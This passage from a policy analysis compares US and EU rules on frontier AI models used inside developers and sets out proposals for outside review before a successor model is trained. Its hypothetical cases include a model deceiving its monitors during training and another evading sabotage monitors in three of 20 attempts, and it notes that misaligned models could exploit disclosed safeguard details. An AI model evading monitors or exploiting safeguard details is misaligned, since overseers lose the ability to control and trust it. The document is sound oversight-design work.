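The protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pre-training researcher alarmed by what she sees may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law. These provisions also do not cover warnings to journalists or to embedded evaluators. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches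 of the Act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and found that the act's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. The New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it has no whistleblower provisions equivalent to California's.

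New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office of its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on the same day, has a similar rule. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee.

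These rules apply before training, as a licence would, but they only require companies to file paperwork. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's register identifies developers but not their internal models. A company could file once and start several training runs before its next renewal.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This limit matters little for released models, because every large developer has customers there, but a company could avoid the law for an unreleased model by keeping it away from its New York staff and computers.

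### Audits that California does not require

Illinois will require compliance audits from 1 January 2028. California has so far regulated auditors but has not required any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which lets the state recognise the most expert of them as "independent verification organizations". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

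Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the standards for auditors as rigorous. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. It must keep its records for ten years. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting audits needed to comply with state law.

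These rules would catch an auditor with shares in the developer, but a company that commissions a voluntary audit still chooses the auditor. Plants in Gujarat lost that choice when auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally. Recognised organisations must disclose funding that bears on their independence, which would at least let outsiders see who pays them.

Under SB 813, an audit can help a developer that is sued over harm from a model, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft gave developers much stronger protection. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified the model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have persuaded more companies to seek certificates and made a lenient certifier more valuable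 to them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared California would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some deadlines and asked for recommendations by 16 November on topics including placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and a "kill switch" checked by the government.

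### Whether the EU Act applies inside the company

The EU's AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model used only inside the company that developed it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides.

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let it act. It covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the Union. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the Act seems to cover a research agent that a developer gives to its staff in Dublin. But the duties concerning large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, apply to models, and the Act covers a model only when its provider places it on the market.

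Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model that runs experiments needs tools and access to computers, so it will almost always be part of a system. Pistillo finds this argument persuasive, and Kwon and Casper agree that it would bring most internal models under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

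The best argument against coverage is in the same recital, under which the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying others with a product or service, as long as this does not affect anyone's rights. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and those built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that commercial model development is not scientific research in this sense.

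Much of the dispute therefore depends on the meaning of "essential". A company would find it hard to call an unreleased model inessential if that model did most of the research for its next product. But it could reply that customers use only the successor, not the model that built it.

The Act also may not apply to a model that its developer uses only in California, because that may not count as use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company shares the model's research results with staff in Europe.

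The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, has the most direct reporting requirements on AI-driven successor training. A signatory that places a model on the market must submit a Model Report describing how it has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. SB 53 does not require companies to report either of these things.

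Signatories also agree to proceed with a model's development only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This comes closer to a condition on training than anything in the state laws. But signatories define the risk tiers and acceptance criteria, so they approve their own training runs.

Article 52 of the Act may give the Commission earlier warning, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. That threshold is normally 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer could object that the Act does not yet apply to a model in training. The notice also concerns computing power, and the provider need not disclose which AI models are doing the research.

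### Three gaps

| Law | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? | What must developers report? | To whom, and when? | Can the recipient stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | No; the attorney general can seek penalties |
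| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the company develops or operates it in New York | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services; every three months; incidents within 72 hours; statement before development | No power over a particular run |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The filing rule covers development | A disclosure statement; compliance audits from 2028 | A state agency, before development | A company may not develop a model without filing |
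| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | They regulate auditors | Nothing; auditors register | Government Operations Agency; registration compulsory from 2029 | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Notice of very large models; Model Reports; serious incidents | European Commission; notice within two weeks; Model Report when the model reaches the market | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, but has no right to approve a run |

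Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws they studied. The first is that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer decides for itself when it must review a research tool.

The second gap is timing. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February while giving it new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company need not update its disclosures early if it considers each change minor. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so a quarterly summary could arrive when the model it covers already has a successor.

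The third gap is that officials cannot check what they receive. State officials get summaries without the underlying test data, and customers, journalists and competitors cannot report problems with a model they have never used. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which regulators can demand documents only from companies they already know to be covered. This matters less for the largest developers, whose identities are already known. Officials know to ask OpenAI about its internal models, but they don't know which models exist. Kwon and Casper accept that closing these gaps would burden harmless experiments if the line between ordinary research and operational use were badly drawn, because the same work on a model can be both.

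### A run that starts on 1 March

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin. It has signed the EU Code and sends its state summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. An unreleased model, A, does most of the research for its successor, B, in all of these offices. The company starts training B on 1 March 2027 and releases nothing until 1 December.

| Date in 2027 | Who learns something | What they learn |
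|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | New York and Illinois | The company develops frontier models |
| By 15 March | European Commission | B will pass the computing threshold, if the company accepts that the Act already applies |
| 31 March | California and New York | A summary of the company's assessment of risk from using A internally |
| 30 June and 30 September | California and New York | Updated summaries, which include B if staff have begun to use it |
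| 1 December | European Commission and the public | A Model Report on B for the Commission; a shorter public report under California law |

On 1 March, the company does not have to tell any American authority that training has begun. California receives its first summary 30 days later, covering the risks of A. A candid company would explain in it that A was designing its own successor, since this may be the riskiest thing A does, but SB 53 does not specifically require this. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, and the state had accepted that as reasonable, the first summary would arrive at the end of June.

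The Commission could learn much more if A's internal use counts as placing it on the market. The company would then also owe a Model Report on A, covering A's use in developing other models, and the Commission could have that report before B's training began. The outcome of the legal dispute therefore determines whether any government learns of A's role while stopping B would still cost the company little.

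Companies must report critical safety incidents sooner. If the company discovers on 10 June that B deceived its monitors during training, and this counts as a critical safety incident, it must notify New York by 13 June and California by 25 June. Neither state could order the company to stop under these laws, but officials could pass the report to other authorities, and California's attorney general could sue if the company had misled the state. An employee responsible for incident risk could also have warned the attorney general at any time since March.

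If Biden's order were still in force, the Commerce Department would have been entitled to know about B before 1 March. Under the permanent rule the department proposed, it could have been notified as early as autumn 2026.

### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, two US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and ban the release of models whose developers did not comply. But Kwon and Casper note that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a model used only inside it. The United States still had no federal law of this kind in September 2026, when OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

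In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). The next month he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), California's governor listed the state's rules on frontier models among those at risk. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

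States kept legislating after Trump's order, while the White House and the companies agreed to the voluntary accord. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes AI executives in Washington endorsing self-regulation in late September, as Newsom decided which of that year's bills to sign.

Developers have a fair argument for a single national law, since they already face different deadlines for reporting the same incident. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is at least about as strict. But Congress could override SB 53 with a law that does not meet that standard. Congress could therefore end the summaries of internal risk that developers must send to California without requiring them to report those risks to anyone else.

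## Proposals for outside review before a successor is trained

No law in force lets an outsider refuse a training run, but researchers, a think tank and two frontier developers have proposed rules that would come closer to allowing this. The mildest would only give outsiders more information. Others would require developers to undergo review by government-licensed reviewers, and a few would let a government agency stop a run before it starts.

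### Fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. The list covers the model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and the rules that govern its use. For example, a developer would disclose how the model scores on public tests of research skill, how long it works without human steering, and whether anyone has tried to make it fool its monitors. The most useful item for judging a successor is the proportion of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews, because it indicates how much of the next model's design a person has looked at.

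Developers would report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. This would narrow the timing gap in California's quarterly summaries. But no one would have to approve a training run, so a developer could start one the same day it answered every question.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and others, is an earlier proposal for overseeing internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, it includes outside evaluations or oversight bodies as well as regular reports. A standing body would at least have to read what the company sent, but it would have only a right to be heard unless the company had to wait for its answer.

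IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish figures on automation, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI models design, but does not recommend requiring this by law. The legal duties it proposes would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents in which a company describes how its models should behave. The weakness of relying on voluntary disclosure is that the companies with the most alarming automation figures have the most reason to keep them private.

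Two of the federal bills that IFP discusses would fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

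IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre of expertise on AI models, to write guidelines for very fast progress. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research. If a project crossed one, the government and the company would consider moving researchers and chips to safety research, society's defences or new products. CAISI would have a strong say but no veto. IFP thinks the main value is in planning early, and does not think automation yet justifies carrying out the plan.

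### Reviewers with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the comprehension-audit proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would make outside review compulsory without having officials do the reviewing. Their 2026 paper, as summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to have them verify compliance. California's new verification organisations are similar, but hiring one is voluntary. Private reviewers could specialise and pay higher salaries than a government agency, but strict ones could lose business if developers were free to choose among them.

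Anthropic proposed its own rules for outside review in June 2026, alongside an essay by Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) adds that the evaluators could be public bodies or private ones that the state approves and inspects. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds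 up the other three.

Those tests would come before release, but by then a company could already have used the model to build the next one. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a risk assessment whenever a frontier company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a training run as well as a release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures.

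The chief executive of a frontier developer was therefore asking that the government be able to block training, but not that developers need its approval to start. Press accounts of the essay mention no deadline for the regulator and no rule that training must wait for its answer, so a run could begin before officials had finished their review.

Amodei has pointed to the FAA as a model for this kind of oversight. But the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and under Anthropic's June proposal, developers would hire their own evaluators. A government could correct this conflict of interest by assigning the evaluators itself, as Gujarat's regulator now does with pollution auditors.

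### Limits on speed and capability

Other proposals would slow the development of successor models regardless of what a reviewer concluded about a particular training run. Bodkin and colleagues report that Eli Lifland and others proposed in 2026 to cap the computing power used for research on making models more capable, and to require a delay before a developer may use a new model in AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a company could label some of its capability research as safety research.

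Amodei's version of the lag is 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a much more capable model could do safety work but could not help to build later frontier models. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying this would "prevent it from accelerating out of control". Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the first model takes six months to build and each model halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total stays under a year however many there are. With a 60-day wait between generations, ten generations take almost two and a half years. A chain in which each model helps to build the next can then produce at most about six models a year, or four with a 90-day wait. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow up to 26.

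Waiting for outside review would not stop progress, because older models could keep working in the meantime. The review would cover only models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could try to avoid it by increasing capability in several smaller steps. The reviewing agency would have to add those steps together.

Amodei's September essay also included capability checkpoints, where further progress would depend on meeting a condition. In November he said he preferred this kind of rule to a cap on computing power. An agency such as CAISI would set thresholds, and the authorities could block the training or use of a model that exceeded a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He did not say what the thresholds should be.

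On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that all frontier developers would share, and argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

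A reviewer could apply a perplexity threshold before training starts, whereas a hacking test needs a trained model. Developers can estimate perplexity beforehand from the size of the run, then measure it during pre-training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty, −log *p*, that a model receives in pre-training, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token, so lower perplexity is better. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

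Perplexity may miss much of what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units, and keep that text out of their training data.

OpenAI proposed that the first threshold should test whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. It did not name a value, a reviewer or a penalty, and the thresholds would bind only developers that accepted them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI separately called for international standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier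 AI*.

OpenAI had been bolder in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which said the world would probably need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year. OpenAI seems to have become less willing to accept outside control as its models have approached the level at which such control would apply. But in 2023 it described the international authority as something for later, and in September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules.

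Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban instead. Their bill would outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a pause or a ban neither feasible nor desirable. A ban would remove the need to weigh safeguards against benefits, but someone would still have to judge, before training, whether a planned model would be too powerful to control.

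### One run under review

A law could combine parts of these proposals. For example, it could require the San Francisco developer described earlier, whose unreleased model A does most of the research for its successor, B, to get approval before it starts training B, which it plans to do on 1 March. The table shows a possible procedure, with illustrative deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Who acts | What happens if they do nothing |
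|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the run, its computing budget and A's part in it | 1 December | Developer | The run may not start |
| Random assignment of a licensed reviewer | 8 December | Agency | The appeal panel names one |
| Full file | 15 January | Developer | The review does not begin |
| Recommendation | 14 February | Reviewer | The agency's own staff take over and the agency publishes the delay |
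| Decision | 21 February | Agency | The run waits and the case goes to the appeal panel |
| Ruling on an appeal | 7 March | Appeal panel | The run waits and the developer may go to court |

The right default when an agency does not respond is not obvious. If silence counted as consent, an overworked agency would approve runs that nobody had read about, but if it counted as refusal with no remedy, officials could block a company by ignoring its file. In this version, the run waits if the agency does not respond, but the case moves to someone else who must answer.

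The file contains the developer's answers to the disclosure list, a safety case, and forecasts of the successor model's perplexity, hacking ability and attempts to evade controls. The developer cannot change the forecasts afterwards. All covered developers pay into a common fund, from which the agency pays the reviewer.

The reviewer works on the developer's premises and repeats some of its tests. Instructed to sabotage an experiment, model A gets past the monitors in three of 20 attempts, although the developer had reported that they caught every attempt. In a comprehension audit, nobody on the team can explain a change that A made to the way B's work will be scored. The reviewer recommends approval on four conditions:

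- The developer must fix the monitoring and pass the test again before it starts.
- A person who can explain it must approve every change that A makes to the training code.
- Training must pause if B's hacking score at any checkpoint exceeds the forecast by an agreed margin.
- B may not work on its own successor for 60 days after its training ends.

The agency adopts all four on 21 February. The developer appeals against the second, arguing that it would take 40 engineers away from other work. The appeal panel has two technical specialists and a retired judge, none of whom holds shares in an AI company. On 7 March the panel limits the second condition to changes in B's training data or in how B's work is scored, since a mistake there could alter B's behaviour without anyone noticing. The developer passes the monitoring test on 10 March and starts the run, nine days late. If the agency had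 refused, the developer could have fixed the problems and reapplied, while continuing small experiments and safety research.

On 5 May, B's hacking score exceeds the forecast by more than the margin, and the run pauses. The reviewer has ten days to recommend whether it should continue, and the agency decides. Because engineers have saved B's weights, the pause delays training without losing the work already done.

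Approval would not protect the developer from lawsuits if the successor later caused harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports and supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable even when they comply with AI legislation.

### Could it work?

An agency might lack the staff for these reviews. IFP recommends 184 people and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. If six developers each started four large runs a year, and each review took ten people six weeks, the 24 reviews would need 1,440 weeks of work, or about 31 people working full time. That number is manageable, but hiring them is harder because the best candidates can earn far more at the companies they would review. Licensed private bodies could pay more, and IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff inside the companies, where they would learn the work. A reviewer does not need to be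 better at AI than the developer to notice that the evidence does not support the conclusion, as METR did in its May review of Anthropic.

The file would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. A rival that learned about a large run months before release could change its own plans, and Charnock and colleagues warn that hackers, or misaligned models, could use details of the safeguards to get around them. They would share the sensitive details only with trusted outsiders and replace raw computing figures with ratios. If reviewers read the file on the developer's computers, the agency would not have to store every company's plans in one place. IFP thinks that leading companies in the United States and China already understand much of the general science, so disclosing it would change little, but it makes an exception for recent breakthroughs. Some leaks are likely anyway, so the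 law would have to penalise reviewers for them, for example by taking away their licences.

Thresholds can go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is a problem for any rule based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, and that regulators may find such rules hard to update. They would instead regulate the large companies that build the models. In the procedure above, a company's size determines whether the law covers it. A crude threshold for filing does little harm, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and a few weeks of reading. The threshold for pausing the run comes from the developer's own forecast, so nobody needs to agree in advance on a dangerous level of hacking skill. A developer could forecast a very high score to avoid a pause, but it would then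 have to justify its safeguards as strong enough for a model with that score.

The research may also move faster than the review. The reviewer receives the full file 45 days before the planned start, while OpenAI's example of dangerously fast progress is a generation of models in about four weeks. At that pace the review would delay every generation, which is what Amodei's waiting period is meant to do. The reviewer could read the file while the developer finished its previous model if progress continued at today's pace. Anthropic has already voluntarily postponed a run by six weeks, so a delay of this length would not ruin a company, but it would postpone whatever good the model would have done. IFP would reduce that loss by encouraging companies to use the idle chips to serve customers or develop applications, which this procedure would allow.

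A national law would not bind rivals in other countries, but much of the pressure on American developers comes from one another, and the law would hold them all to the same timetable. Anthropic, for example, could no longer cite OpenAI's haste as a reason for its own. China is a harder case. IFP accepts that enforcing rules only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage, and recommends talks between the two governments and the development of technology that would let countries verify one another's training. Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, which would give American companies more room to be careful. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports him, since a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. But export controls may also make China less willing to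 agree to any limits.

Reviewers could also come to side with the companies, as some FAA managers did with Boeing. It would help to assign reviewers at random, pay them centrally, publish the reasons for their decisions, and require them to wait before joining a developer. But with so few developers, a randomly assigned reviewer would soon return to the same one.

### What governments gain from a yes

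The procedure takes the final decision away from people who own shares in the developer, but the officials who would make it also have secondary interests. Governments want economic growth and want their own companies to lead. Donald Trump has argued for milder rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies make the same argument about their competitors. An agency that answered to a president who held this view would find it hard to refuse a training run.

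Governments also use the models. IFP recommends that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and breaks codes, share data on how AI affects its productivity. Officials who want a stronger model for spying or defence have a reason to approve it, and they may accept risks to the public that they would not accept from a purely commercial product. IFP's plans for CAISI would create a milder conflict, because the centre would contract with developers to support their safety research while also advising on when their work had become too dangerous. If CAISI also approved training runs, it would be deciding whether to approve the work of companies it supports.

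Politicians could also misuse the power to refuse a training run. An administration might delay a run by a company that had criticised it, or approve one by a company whose owner was an ally. Amodei has asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom. His proposal to limit reviews to four kinds of risk would help, since officials could not refuse a model because of its political opinions. They might still use a technical doubt as a pretext for a political decision, and an appeal panel would be most useful then.

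Letting states make stricter rules would reduce the danger that a federal agency approves everything. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard, and Mowshowitz agrees that states must stay free to set stricter rules for frontier models. If the federal agency approved a dangerous training run to stay ahead of China, a state could still object. But a developer might then have to satisfy several governments, each with its own politics, and any one of them could stop a harmless run.
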